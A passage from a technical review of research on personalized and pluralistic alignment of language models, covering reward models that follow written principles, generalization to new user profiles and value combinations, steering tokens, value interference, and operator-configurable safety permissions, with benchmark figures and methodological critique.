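Some of these problems are smaller when the model judges answers rather than writes them. A reward model scores answers, usually to guide another model's training. Conventional reward models learn one fixed standard from examples of preferred and rejected answers. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to apply whatever written principle comes with the request. Each principle is a very short value profile, such as a preference for concise language without jargon.

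The researchers wrote 200 principles by hand, in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. They sampled 50 for a benchmark, RABench, and trained on the other 150, with requests from a different source. The test principles are still of a familiar kind, because the same people wrote both sets, and both cover all five categories. For example, 36 of the 200 principles are about tone, so if the sampling was even across categories, about 27 of those were in training.

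To build RABench, Yu and colleagues had ten language models answer each request while trying to follow a principle. Four strong models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm extracted the longest ordering that enough of these models supported. Two people checked every ranking, and the 1,002 that both accepted are equivalent to 31,806 comparisons between pairs of answers.

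The training set has about 4,000 examples, made in the same way but without the human check. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each example, the model writes several evaluations, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking. A formula rewards each evaluation mainly for its agreement with the reference ranking, and training makes evaluations with above-average rewards more likely.

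| Model | Pairs ranked correctly on new principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Same data, SFT in place of GRPO | 62.3% |

Training on 150 principles raised accuracy on 50 new ones by 10.6 points, enough for a small model to match GPT-4.1. This gain is better evidence of generalization than Janus's lead over other models, because both sides of this comparison received the same principles. However, the four models that ranked the test answers also supplied the training rankings, so RewardAnything may have learned their shared tendencies along with the principles.

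As with Janus, a model can do fairly well without reading the principles. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The version without principles gets 67.4%, so its advantage over guessing is more than half of RewardAnything's. A conventional reward model called FsfairX gets 71.4%. This is probably because the language models that follow a principle best also write the best answers in general, so a reward model that prefers good writing often picks the right answer.

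The most surprising result is that SFT on the same data left the model 9 points worse on new principles than it had been before training. Yu and colleagues suggest that SFT tends to memorize, while GRPO generalizes. That may be right, but the comparison covers only new principles, so it can't show whether the model did well on its training principles, as it should have if it had memorized them. Another possible cause is that SFT taught the model to answer without reasoning, since the training data contain scores and rankings but no reasoning. Reasoning matters a lot in this task, since RewardAnything's own accuracy falls to 73.9% without it. Janus improved with SFT, but it was trained to write answers rather than rank them, and on about fifty times as many examples.

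Yu and colleagues also tried a principle from outside their list, under which a model should refuse harmful requests gently and refuse fewer harmless ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 requests, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests and offered more alternatives when it did refuse. Because this test covered a single principle, it can only illustrate what is possible.

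### Profiles of new people

Invented profiles don't belong to real people, so no one's choices can show whether the model understood the description. Tests on real people can supply those choices, and the cleanest come from Sorensen and colleagues. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model, to predict the ratings of people it had not trained on. As a baseline, they trained a second copy on the same ratings without any information about the raters.

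The difference between the two copies gives what they call the usable information in a profile:

$$I(\text{profile}) = H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item}) - H(\text{rating} \mid \text{item}, \text{profile})$$

Each *H* is a model's average loss on new raters, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rating the person chose. If nothing the model learned from profiles applied to new people, the two losses would be equal and the information would be zero.

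The study covers six datasets. On the four large ones, which deal with political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgments, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the loss significantly. In the moral dataset, each "rater" is a value, right or duty rather than a person. The two small datasets gave noisier results. Sorensen and colleagues also gave the model the past ratings from which Gemini had inferred each profile. The profiles kept over 70% of the usable information that those ratings held about new raters.

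The predictions also changed in sensible directions. The researchers picked pairs of profiles for which the model's predictions differed most, then asked Gemini to work out which profile went with which prediction. Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only these extreme pairs, so it doesn't show how well the model handles finer differences.

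A further experiment shows that new raters may differ little from those a model has already seen. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into a few clusters and gave everyone in a cluster the same profile. For toxic replies and political opinions, eight shared profiles predicted new raters about as well as individual profiles did. Two shared profiles preserved 60% of the usable information for toxic replies and 51% for political opinions. A model could therefore do well on these datasets by recognizing a few familiar types, such as people who tolerate offensive language and people who don't. Clusters worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments, so success on those datasets is better evidence that a model can use an individual description.

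Predicting a rating is easier than writing an answer that suits someone. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the second task with a dataset about 50 famous people, chosen to represent 11 areas of disagreement, including diet and politics. GPT-4 wrote questions for each person and picked the answer that the person would prefer, and human annotators agreed with its choices 78% of the time. The researchers trained a model with DPO on four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until everyone had been in the test group. GPT-4 also inferred each person's profile from a few preferred answers, without being given the person's name.

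The next table gives each model's average win rate when GPT-4 compared its answers for new people with those of the other three.

| | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, a similar model without profile training | 48% | 42% |
| Model trained on other people's profiles | 47% | 63% |

Adding a profile made Zephyr's answers worse by 6 points and the profile-trained model's answers better by 16. Without a profile the two models were about equal, so the trained model's advantage doesn't come from better writing in general. Janus's results separate the effect of the profile from general writing quality less clearly. But the comparison is small, with two questions per person, and the judge had also written the profiles and chosen the preferred answers.

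Tang and colleagues also show that the type of question matters. Half of their questions were ones a particular person might ask, and half were ones that people in the same area would disagree about. A model trained on a single person improved on other people's personal questions but not at all on the divisive ones. Evidently, some of the preferences it learned from that person were ones almost anyone would share. On a test made up of such questions, a model would appear to generalize well to new people even if it used no information about them.

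The new people in this study were also of a familiar kind, because the researchers balanced the groups by area of disagreement. A model tested on one politician, for example, had normally trained on others. When the researchers left a whole area out of training instead, most of the findings held, but politics and family were difficult.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* describes models trained on profiles that summarize the posts of users of Bluesky, a social network, and tested on users from separate datasets of films, books, news and music. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on profiles that a language model had invented. With Gemma 3 4B, the F1 score for predicting which books people would like (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.309 before training to 0.510 with invented profiles and 0.643 with Bluesky profiles. The score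 for films rose much less, from 0.388 to 0.456. Training made the results for music worse, which the paper attributes partly to a shortage of musical content in the profiles. In these recommendation tasks, the model sees a person's past choices rather than a written profile, so the gains show that profile training can help with new people but not that the model follows new written profiles.

Other papers disagree on how well personalization works for new users. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (2026) describes training on 1.3 million personalized examples and reports an average accuracy gain of 17.06% on four benchmarks and strong adaptation to novel preferences. But *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists new users with little feedback as a persistent weakness of personalized reward models. In *Personalize Your LLM* (2025), an SFT-based method called ALOE struggled with users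 outside its training data, which the paper tentatively attributes to overfitting to its training users. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that findings also conflict on whether personalized methods beat non-personalized ones at all.

The disagreement probably comes partly from the form in which the model receives information about the user. The ALOE test used histories of past behaviour, from which a model must infer what the person wants. A written profile states this directly, in words the model already understands from pretraining. Tang and colleagues compared several forms and found that short, accurate descriptions generalized to new people better than samples of the person's preferred answers. A numerical summary of each user did well on personal questions but poorly on divisive ones.

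Scores on new users also need to be compared with a baseline, because a method can do well by learning what most people like. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), models that see no profile still pick the user's preferred answer more often than chance, and the best frontier model tested stays below 76% in every domain. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) applies a version of the profile-swap test to studies where language models stand in for survey participants. It keeps each participant's real answers fixed, reassigns the model's predictions to other participants 10,000 times, and recalculates the accuracy after removing the average answer to each question. The paper concludes that richer personas do not make the predictions faithful to individuals. It studies survey answers rather than assistants that follow instructions, and a model might obey "Be brief" without being able to predict how the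 person who wrote it would vote. Still, the result is a reason for caution about inferring from good average scores that a model has understood a new person.

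## New combinations of familiar traits

A model that has learned to answer briefly and to write for experts may still give a poor answer to a chemist with a doctorate who wants a brief one. The significance of such a failure depends on how the two traits appeared in the model's training data. Tests of new combinations come in three grades.

A recombination test combines traits that each appeared with other traits in training, but not with each other. For example, training might have paired brevity with concern for animals, and expertise with concern for cost, while the test pairs brevity with expertise. A first-combination test includes at least one trait that appeared only alone in training. A larger-combination test includes more traits at once than any training example did. A single profile can fit more than one of these descriptions.

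Tests of whether models can recombine familiar traits predate value profiles. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, designed a dialogue model to learn attributes from some combinations and produce others. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024) brings together four datasets with between eight and forty combinations of attributes such as sentiment and tense. In its easiest protocol, the model trains on all but a few combinations. Each attribute is a label with a few settings, so it is easy to list every combination and withhold some, which is harder to do with free-text profiles.

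### What to expect of independent traits

Three demands are harder to satisfy than one, even for a model that combines them perfectly well, because there are more ways to fail. Suppose a model satisfies trait *i* with probability $p_i$, and success on one trait has no bearing on success on another. Then

$$P(\text{all satisfied}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a model expresses each of three traits correctly 90% of the time, and the traits are independent, it gets all three right about 73% of the time (0.9³). With eight traits, the figure is 43%. A fall from 90% on single traits to 73% on triples is therefore not evidence that the model has trouble combining traits. An average score per clause would not show this decline, because it stays at 90% however many clauses the profile has.

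Suppose a model expresses each of three traits in 90% of its answers when that trait is tested alone. Traits need not be independent, so if those rates hold when the traits are combined, the share of answers expressing all three can range from 70%, if no answer fails on more than one trait, to 90%, if the same answers fail on all three. A share below 70% means the model expresses at least one trait less often in combination than alone. This is called interference, and it can happen with familiar combinations as well as new ones.

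### Skills learned one at a time

Some models fall far short of this standard. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to write short texts that display named language skills, such as rhetorical devices or forms of reasoning. GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the model's output. The training texts included 53 literary and rhetorical skills, which appeared alone, in pairs and in triples. Another 48 skills, of other kinds, appeared only alone. To succeed, a text had to display every requested skill, stay on topic, make sense and keep to a length limit.

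| Training texts | Pairs: skills combined in training | Pairs: skills trained only alone | Triples: skills combined in training | Triples: skills trained only alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 28% | 2% | 4% |
| Single skills | 15% | 43% | 0% | 5% |
| Single skills and pairs | 50% | 75% | 12% | 25% |
| Single skills, pairs and triples | 51% | 78% | 24% | 37% |

The model in the second row had not yet trained on any combinations of skills, so the column headings describe only the later rows. Training on single skills raised its success rate for one literary or rhetorical skill from 52% to 87%, but its success rate for pairs fell slightly, to 15%. If success on each skill were independent, the rate for pairs would have been 76%. The length limit explains some of the shortfall, because the model had to fit two skills into one sentence, the same length it was allowed for one skill.

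Adding pairs to the training data helped much more. It raised success on pairs of the 53 skills by 35 points, and on pairs of the other 48 skills, which the model had practised only one at a time, by 32 points. This supports the idea that a model can learn to combine things in general, not just the particular things it has practised combining. The main findings also held when Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade the texts, in case GPT-4 was favouring models trained on its own writing.

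The low absolute scores matter less because Llama 2 13B is a small model from 2023 and GPT-4 could already combine five skills reasonably well.

### A learned word for "and"

Skills like these are hard to grade. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* by choosing 15 behaviours that a program can check. These behaviours concern the answer's language, word count, capitalization and number of sentences.

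A language model receives each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. For every behaviour the researchers added one new token and trained only that token's embedding, leaving the model itself unchanged. The model served as its own teacher. As teacher it read the request with a written instruction such as "Answer in Spanish", and as student it read the same request with the new token in place of the instruction. Training adjusted the embedding to minimize

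$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\big(p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request, instruction}) \,\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request, token})\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and is zero when they match. Each behaviour had ten paraphrased instructions, so that the token would capture the behaviour rather than one wording.

In a second stage, the researchers froze the behaviour tokens and trained one more token, "and", to stand between two of them. They trained it on pairs of behaviours from different categories, using 11 of the behaviours. A penalty kept the embedding of "and" at right angles to the behaviour embeddings so that it wouldn't become a copy of one of them.

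The remaining four behaviours were responding in German, in title case, in 70 to 90 words, and in three sentences. Each had its own trained token, but none was used in training "and". Every new pair in the test includes at least one of these four, so the test measures how well behaviours combine when at least one has never been combined before. It doesn't measure whether behaviours already combined with others work in new pairs, because training covered all the cross-category pairs of the other 11.

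The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, the study's main model. An answer succeeds only if it satisfies every demand, and the success rates are averages over all orders of the demands. The adjusted gap is the drop in success rate from familiar to new combinations, minus the same drop with plain instructions.

| Method | Pairs, familiar → new | Adjusted gap | Triples, familiar → new | Adjusted gap |
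|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 90.7% → 71.8% | (baseline) | 83.7% → 54.0% | (baseline) |
| Learned "and" token | 90.9% → 76.9% | −4.9 | 83.1% → 59.5% | −6.1 |
| "And" token plus instructions | 92.2% → 76.3% | −3.0 | 87.9% → 62.9% | −4.7 |
| Behaviour tokens with no "and" | 81.3% → 62.1% | 0.3 | 59.6% → 33.2% | −3.3 |
| Merged adapters | 81.5% → 44.8% | 17.8 | 58.4% → 17.6% | 11.1 |

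The new pairs are harder than those used in training, so the "and" token's fall from 90.9% to 76.9% does not by itself show a 14-point failure to generalize. Plain instructions, which had no training on this split of the behaviours, fell by 18.9 points on the same items. One reason for the difficulty, which Radevski and colleagues point out, is that German and title case conflict. Correct German capitalizes nouns and leaves most other words in lower case, whereas title case capitalizes every word. A model that struggles with this pair would struggle even if it had seen many examples of the pair in training.

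The four held-out behaviours are also harder individually. When given a behaviour's own token, the model satisfied the 11 familiar behaviours 94.7% of the time and the held-out ones 83.2%. If success on each behaviour were independent, the model would satisfy both behaviours in a pair about 79% of the time when one was held out and 69% when both were. Most new pairs have only one held-out behaviour, so the observed 76.9% is roughly the score expected from a model that has no difficulty combining behaviours.

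The negative adjusted gap is less impressive than it looks because both methods were above 90% on familiar pairs, so an improvement could hardly show up except on new ones. Qwen3-8B is also the most favourable of the seven models tested. In four of the models, the "and" token and plain instructions were within one point of each other on new pairs, and in Gemma3-4B the token did 2.5 points worse. The results do support the claim that training on 11 behaviours generally did not harm performance on combinations involving the other four.

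The gap means something different for the merged adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here trained on one behaviour, and the researchers merged several by discarding some of the weights at random and averaging the rest. No adapter had trained on any pair, so the "familiar" pairs were just as new to this method as the held-out ones. The adjusted gap of 17.8 points therefore means that merging damaged the held-out behaviours more than the others, not that it failed on new pairs in particular. As with Zhao and colleagues' single skills, parts that work alone can fail when combined without any training on combinations.

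### More traits, and the order they come in

The "and" token was trained only on pairs, so every triple tested it on a larger combination than any in its training. On triples of the 11 familiar behaviours it succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with the 85% expected if each behaviour succeeded or failed independently. Adding a third behaviour therefore reduced success by almost no more than the extra chance of failure would explain.

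If the behaviours were independent, triples with one held-out behaviour would score about 75% and those with two would score 66%, but the observed average was 59.5%. Plain instructions did worse, at 54.0%, so the training of "and" can't be the main cause of the shortfall. More likely, some of these demands conflict, and adding a third makes the conflict harder to work around.

Radevski and colleagues also tested four demands at once on Qwen3-14B by adding a requirement to answer in JSON, a data format. The fourth demand reduced the "and" token's success rate from 76.3% to 53.5%, while the rate for plain instructions fell only from 70.6% to 64.4%. The researchers treat the token's remaining success as strong evidence of a genuine operator for combining behaviours.

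The "and" token probably did not capture the ordinary meaning of "and", because its results depended heavily on the order of the demands, which should make little difference. With four demands, the difference between the best and worst order of each set averaged 60 points. Using the token together with written instructions reduced that difference to 25.5 points and raised success to 67.5%, the best result for four demands.

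Order matters for ordinary text too. With plain instructions, Qwen3-14B's success varied with order by an average of 5.2 points for pairs and 11.2 points for triples, although reordering the sentences didn't change their meaning. If an experimenter always lists the clauses of a value profile in the same order, they could mistake an effect of position for a failure to combine traits, which is a reason to test each profile in several orders.

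Adding triples to the training for "and" seemed to hurt Qwen3-14B. Its success rate fell from 68.0% to 63.9% on new triples and from 75.2% to 73.8% on new pairs. In Qwen3-8B, the same change had almost no effect on new triples (59.5% against 59.7%) and made the results less sensitive to order. Radevski and colleagues conclude that larger models can learn to combine traits by training on pairs alone.

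A four-point difference is weak evidence for that conclusion. When the researchers varied the strength of the right-angle penalty in the 4B model, success on new triples ranged from 51.3% to 60.7% with no steady pattern, so other small changes in training could easily produce a four-point difference.

Two studies that updated whole models found instead that more complicated examples helped. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2 learned more from about 8,000 texts, a quarter of them showing three skills, than from 10,000 texts showing only one or two. The advantage extended even to combining pairs of skills. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on requests with up to six checkable constraints, such as length limits or required keywords. Training on up to five or six constraints worked better than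 stopping at three, even though requests had at most three constraints in one test and two in the other. The contrast may arise because a single embedding has much less capacity than a whole model to absorb complicated examples.

### Values get in each other's way

The behaviours in the steering-token study are constraints on language, length and format, not values, and a program can check each one without interpreting the answer's meaning. They are also mostly separate, since limiting an answer to four sentences doesn't affect whether it is in Spanish. Values overlap in meaning, so an answer that gives more weight to animal welfare may well say more about the environment and less about price. Applying the independence yardstick to values therefore requires first measuring how much changing one value affects another.

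Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, measured this in ten models, using 32 values, rights and duties from four theories. They mostly steered by prompt, telling the model to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of them. Another language model then ranked each answer against texts of known intensity, which gave a score from −10 to 10. Ranking was steadier than asking for a score directly. Models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value 48% of the time with direct scores and 29% of the time with ranking.

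When the prompt named two similar values, their effects roughly added up. Asking for one more strongly than the other shifted the answers in about the requested proportion. Opposed values traded off, and the model tended to favour one of them. For example, when the prompt rejected both conformity and hedonism, one score often fell sharply while the other hardly moved or rose a little.

When a prompt specified five values at once, the one it marked as strongly valued largely determined the outcome. Rejected values usually moved only towards neutral. If the prompt strongly favoured universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and strongly rejected benevolence (concern for those close to oneself), universalism pulled benevolence back towards neutral. A strong request for universalism could also lower conformity, even when the prompt asked for slightly more conformity. A profile with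 five value clauses may therefore behave like one with a single strong clause and four weak ones.

A combination can also work better than a direct request. When the models were told to reject conformity, their answers still scored +4.7 for it on average. When they were told to reject its two components, which concern obeying rules and avoiding upsetting other people, their answers scored −1.7. When they were told to favor benevolence, the two approaches gave nearly the same result, 6.5 for the direct request and 6.7 for the components.

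Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, give this interference a measure. They steered a model towards one value and had an LLM judge compare each answer with the unsteered answer to the same question. Their net steering effect is

$$\text{NSE} = P(\text{more of the target value}) - P(\text{more of another value})$$

where the second probability is an average over all the values that the experimenter didn't ask for. If a request for animal welfare makes the answer more opinionated about everything, both probabilities rise and the net effect stays near zero.

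Their method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Each value has a direction $d_i$ of length one in activation space, and steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activations. The overlap between two directions is $G_{ij} = d_i^{\top} d_j$. If the overlap is 0.7, moving the activations by 1 along one direction also moves them by 0.7 along the other. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the overlaps between directions that changed the model's answers were between 0.70 and 0.85.

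The remedy is to put the overlaps in a matrix **G** and multiply the requested amounts **w** by its inverse. With two values that overlap by 0.7, a request for the first alone, **w** = (1, 0), becomes

$$\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.7^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.7 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.96 \\ -1.37 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model gets a push of 1.96 towards the first value and a push of 1.37 away from the second. Because the two directions have an overlap of 0.7, the total is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 along the first direction and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 along the second. The closer the two directions are, the larger the opposing pushes have to be.

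On 200 questions about climate, the correction raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points. The four values were accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the interests of future generations. Most of the improvement came from less emphasis on the values that weren't the target. The judge found more of them in the steered answer than in the unsteered one in 49.4% of comparisons before the correction and 42.9% after it. For the target value, the figure rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. Since 50% means no change, the corrected answers gave the other values less emphasis than unsteered answers would. That may be wrong for a user's profile, because a shampoo buyer who asks for animal welfare, for example, hasn't asked to hear less about safety.

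When Pan and colleagues divided the same subject into eight or ten values, the uncorrected method's net effect fell to about −3.5 points, meaning that asking for one value raised the others more, on average, than the one requested. With twelve values, the net effect was back at +6.0. With the correction, the effect stayed positive throughout.

Telling the model in words which value to emphasize, the tested method closest to a written profile, had a net effect of 16.9 points, at least as good as corrected steering. The researchers then asked for two or three values together, with an instruction to emphasize those equally and not the rest. Over five such mixtures, the net effect of prompting averaged 6.2 points, and no mixture exceeded 9.0. Corrected steering averaged 1.9 points and uncorrected steering −2.6, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

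Some of that fall comes from the measure, which averages a small improvement over several requested values. Pan and colleagues therefore also compared the whole pattern of changes with the pattern requested, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact opposite. Prompting scored 0.58, corrected steering 0.28 and uncorrected steering −0.30. Even prompting, the best method, matched the requested mixture only loosely, and the test covered four broad values in a single subject area.

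Neither study can show a generalization gap, because neither trained a model on some combinations of values and tested it on others. Their results do show that such a test needs a baseline model with no profile training, because that model may also have trouble handling universalism and conformity together.

### Weightings between known extremes

Some systems receive the combination as numbers instead of clauses, so it is easy to give them weightings that were not used in training. *One Model for All* describes a model trained on 11 weightings of two objectives, such as humour and helpfulness, ranging from all of one to all of the other in steps of a tenth. The numbers go at the start of the prompt. On four random sets of new weightings, the model showed no obvious loss of quality, and its rewards still followed the requested balance.

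This is interpolation over short distances, because the training points are a tenth apart and any new weighting of two objectives is within 0.05 of one used in training. Training only on the two extremes and testing the mixtures would be a first-combination test, while testing the extremes after training on the middle of the range would require extrapolation.

### The missing experiment on value clauses

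Searches have found no study that deliberately withholds combinations of value clauses from profile training, though one may exist. Lee and colleagues' test of Janus unintentionally comes close. Each of their system messages combines four preferences, and most of the exact combinations in the test were probably absent from training. But their scores don't distinguish pairs of preferences that appeared together in training from pairs that didn't.

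The materials for a deliberate test exist. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a way to tune a model on one value at a time. A language model reads pairs of answers from six existing datasets and estimates, for each of 66 values, which answer a judge committed to that value would prefer, or whether the judge would have no preference. The 66 values form 2,145 pairs. For a recombination test, a researcher could write training profiles that combine the values in some of these pairs and withhold the rest for testing. Every value in a withheld pair would still have to appear in training, combined with other values. The researcher could add a first-combination test by leaving a few values out of all the joint profiles while still training on them singly.

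The test would need a baseline from before profile training, more than one clause order, and a separate score for each value. Without the separate scores, a researcher couldn't distinguish a model that never learned to put small farmers first from one that couldn't combine that priority with brevity.

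## Values that were absent from training

Recombination tests withhold only pairings of values. A harder test withholds a value altogether, as when no training profile mentions small farmers.

### A missing item or a missing category

A test on a value absent from training is harder when the researchers also remove similar values. Suppose the training profiles omit farmers but include demands about factory wages, fair-trade labels and local shops. Farmers are then a held-out item, and a model can do quite well by treating them like factory workers and recommending a brand with a fair-trade label. If the researchers also remove those demands, the livelihoods of the people behind a product become a held-out category, and the model has no similar value to copy.

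A held-out category is therefore the better test of whether a model has learned a general rule. A model that follows the description should pass both tests, while one that links phrases to styles of answer could pass the first and fail on the held-out category.

Many results on "unseen" values concern new items from categories that were in the training data. In the reward-model test by Yu and colleagues, for instance, the new principles came from the same categories as the training principles. Researchers also partly decide where a category ends. If a taxonomy lists weapons separately from violence, a researcher can train on one and hold out the other, although the model may handle the two in much the same way.

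### Permissions for three untrained categories

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) held out whole categories of content when training a model that writes answers. Each profile is a system message, called a safety configuration, in which an operator says which kinds of normally restricted content the model may produce. A game studio, for example, might allow violence but not sexual content.

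Zhang and colleagues grouped their training requests by topic and derived eight risk categories: violence, discrimination and verbal abuse, financial crime and theft, privacy violations, drugs, weapons, sexual content, and other harms. Each configuration allows some subset of these. Each of ten handwritten templates turns a subset into a system message that defines the allowed categories and, in the published examples, tells the model to stay safe in all the others. Eight categories give 256 subsets, or 2,560 configurations across the ten templates. But they held out weapons, drugs and sexual content, which leaves at most 32 subsets and 320 configurations for training.

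They paired each of about 40,000 requests with four subsets, chosen so that the request was acceptable under some subsets and not others.

Their method, CoSAlign, then ranks several answers to each request with an error score. The score rises by 0.1 for each allowed kind of risky content in the answer, by 3 for each disallowed kind, and by 1 if the answer doesn't address the request. Suppose a screenwriter asks for a fight between two rivals, and the configuration allows violence but not verbal abuse. A scene with punches but no verbal abuse scores 0.1, a refusal scores 1, and a scene with both punches and verbal abuse scores 3.1. If the configuration allows neither, the scores become 3, 1 and 6, so the refusal ranks first.

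The preferred answer in a training pair never contains disallowed content and always has a lower error score than the rejected answer. The procedure produced 122,000 pairs. The researchers used them to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The main test has eight configurations with 400 requests each. Five allow only trained categories or nothing. Of the other three, one allows drugs, one allows sexual content, and one allows both violence and weapons. Each configuration includes requests for allowed content and requests for disallowed content, and most also include requests that mix the two.

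### How the CoSA-Score works

A model that refused everything would never break a rule, and a model that answered everything would always be helpful. The CoSA-Score is built so that neither does well. Each answer gets a helpfulness rating *h* between 0 and 1, and a compliance value *f* of +1 if all its content is allowed or −1 if any of it is not. The score is the average product over *n* answers:

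$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i f_i$$

Suppose an operator allows violence, and a model receives four requests. It writes an excellent fight scene (1 × 1 = 1) and a mediocre one (0.6 × 1 = 0.6). It refuses the third request (0). It answers the fourth with good instructions for identity theft, which the operator did not allow (0.8 × −1 = −0.8). The score is the average of these four results, 0.2. Refusing the fourth request would have raised it to 0.4.

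Even an ideal model would score well below 1, because the best reply to a wholly disallowed request is usually a refusal, which scores 0. Scores on two sets of configurations are therefore comparable only if the mix of requests is similar, and here the mixes differ. In the published breakdown, 45% of requests under the trained configurations are wholly disallowed and 17% are mixed, compared with 31% and 32% under the three new ones. Mixed requests need the most care because the model has to fulfil one part and leave out the other.

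### How much of the training carried over

The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the first row, the model had the configuration in its system message but no training on configurations. Each cell gives the figure for the trained configurations, then for the three new ones.

| | CoSA-Score | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.182 → 0.091 | 23.7% → 14.7% | 2.0% → 2.9% |
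| After SFT | 0.238 → 0.189 | 47.5% → 40.4% | 17.2% → 15.8% |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.408 → 0.293 | 52.0% → 42.8% | 5.2% → 8.0% |

The fully trained model scores 0.408 on the trained configurations and 0.293 on the new ones. The raw gap is 0.115, more than a quarter of the score on the trained configurations. The untrained model has a gap of 0.091 on the same requests, and subtracting that leaves an adjusted gap of only 0.024. Training raised the score by 0.226 on the trained configurations and by 0.202 on the new ones, so about 89% of the gain carried over.

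That is a strong result for categories that no training configuration had allowed, but the two stages of training contributed differently. SFT mainly made the model more willing to help. Across allowed and disallowed content together, the share of helpful answers rose by 39 points on both sets of configurations, so the willingness carried over almost completely. But a model can become more willing to help without using the configuration. Much of the new help was against the rules, which is why SFT alone reached only 0.189 on the new configurations.

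DPO made the model's helpful answers more likely to stay within a configuration's limits, though less reliably on new configurations than on trained ones. After SFT, 73% of helpful answers stayed within the limits on trained configurations and 72% did on new ones. DPO raised these figures to 91% and 84%. After DPO, the rate of helpful but disallowed answers was 5.2% on trained configurations and 8.0% on new ones. DPO raised the score by 0.170 on trained configurations and by 0.104 on new ones, about 61% as much.

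The share of the gain that carried over also depended on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through SFT only, and about 68% of its gain carried over, with an adjusted gap of 0.059. The shares were about 78% for GPT-4o and 76% for GPT-4o mini, which received only the SFT stage of CoSAlign. Llama Instruct's share may be higher because its original safety training had made it especially strict about drugs, weapons and sex. Its low starting score of 0.091 would then partly reflect that strictness rather than the difficulty of the task, and relaxing it would count as generalization. Five worked examples in the prompt raised its scores before training to 0.217 and 0.141, and about 80% of the gain measured from that baseline carried over.

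In the paper's results, the model produced the held-out kinds of content less often than the trained kinds when the configuration allowed neither. It was therefore not producing material about drugs or weapons indiscriminately. This counts against the possibility that the model had become more permissive in general, without connecting the new permissions to the new content. Comparing its answers to the same drug-related requests with and without the permission would test this directly.

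The evidence is also limited because only three test configurations were new, and 1,200 requests can't make up for so few. One of the three combines weapons with violence, which was a trained category, and 130 of its 150 wholly allowed requests involve both. GPT-4o judged the test answers after versions of it had written and scored the training answers, which can inflate the carry-over share. Each configuration also describes what the new category covers, while a profile that only reads "Put small farmers' livelihoods before cost" gives a model much less information.

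Permissions are also simpler than most values. To follow a new permission, a model has to recognize a kind of content and stop refusing it, whereas the clause about farmers requires it to work out which shampoo ingredients come from small farms, whether buying them helps, and how much extra cost is reasonable. The carry-over share is therefore likely to be higher for permissions than for values like that one.

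### Six new objectives for a model that edits answers

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested values closer to those in an ordinary profile. The MetaAligner model rewrites another model's answer to better meet a given list of objectives, each described in a sentence.

The training examples came from existing pairs of answers that had been compared on each objective. If one answer is more honest and the other more helpful, the pair yields two examples. The model must turn the more helpful answer into the more honest one when the listed objective is "honesty", and do the reverse when it is "helpfulness". As with the reversed rankings in CoSAlign, the right output depends on the description.

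The version in this test had been trained on four objectives: following instructions, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Yang and colleagues had it edit answers to 2,700 requests as they added six new objectives to the list, one at a time. The new objectives were for answers to be specific, factual, readable, fair, free of repetition and concise. GPT-4 compared the edited answers with reference answers on each objective.

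With the 7-billion-parameter editor, adding an objective raised the win rate on that objective by 25.2 points for specificity, 17.5 for readability and 14.5 for factuality. The average win rate on the six objectives absent from training was 48.5% with this editor and 61.25% with a 13-billion-parameter one. The smallest editor, with 1.1 billion parameters, gained little on most of the six. Win rates were generally higher on the trained objectives.

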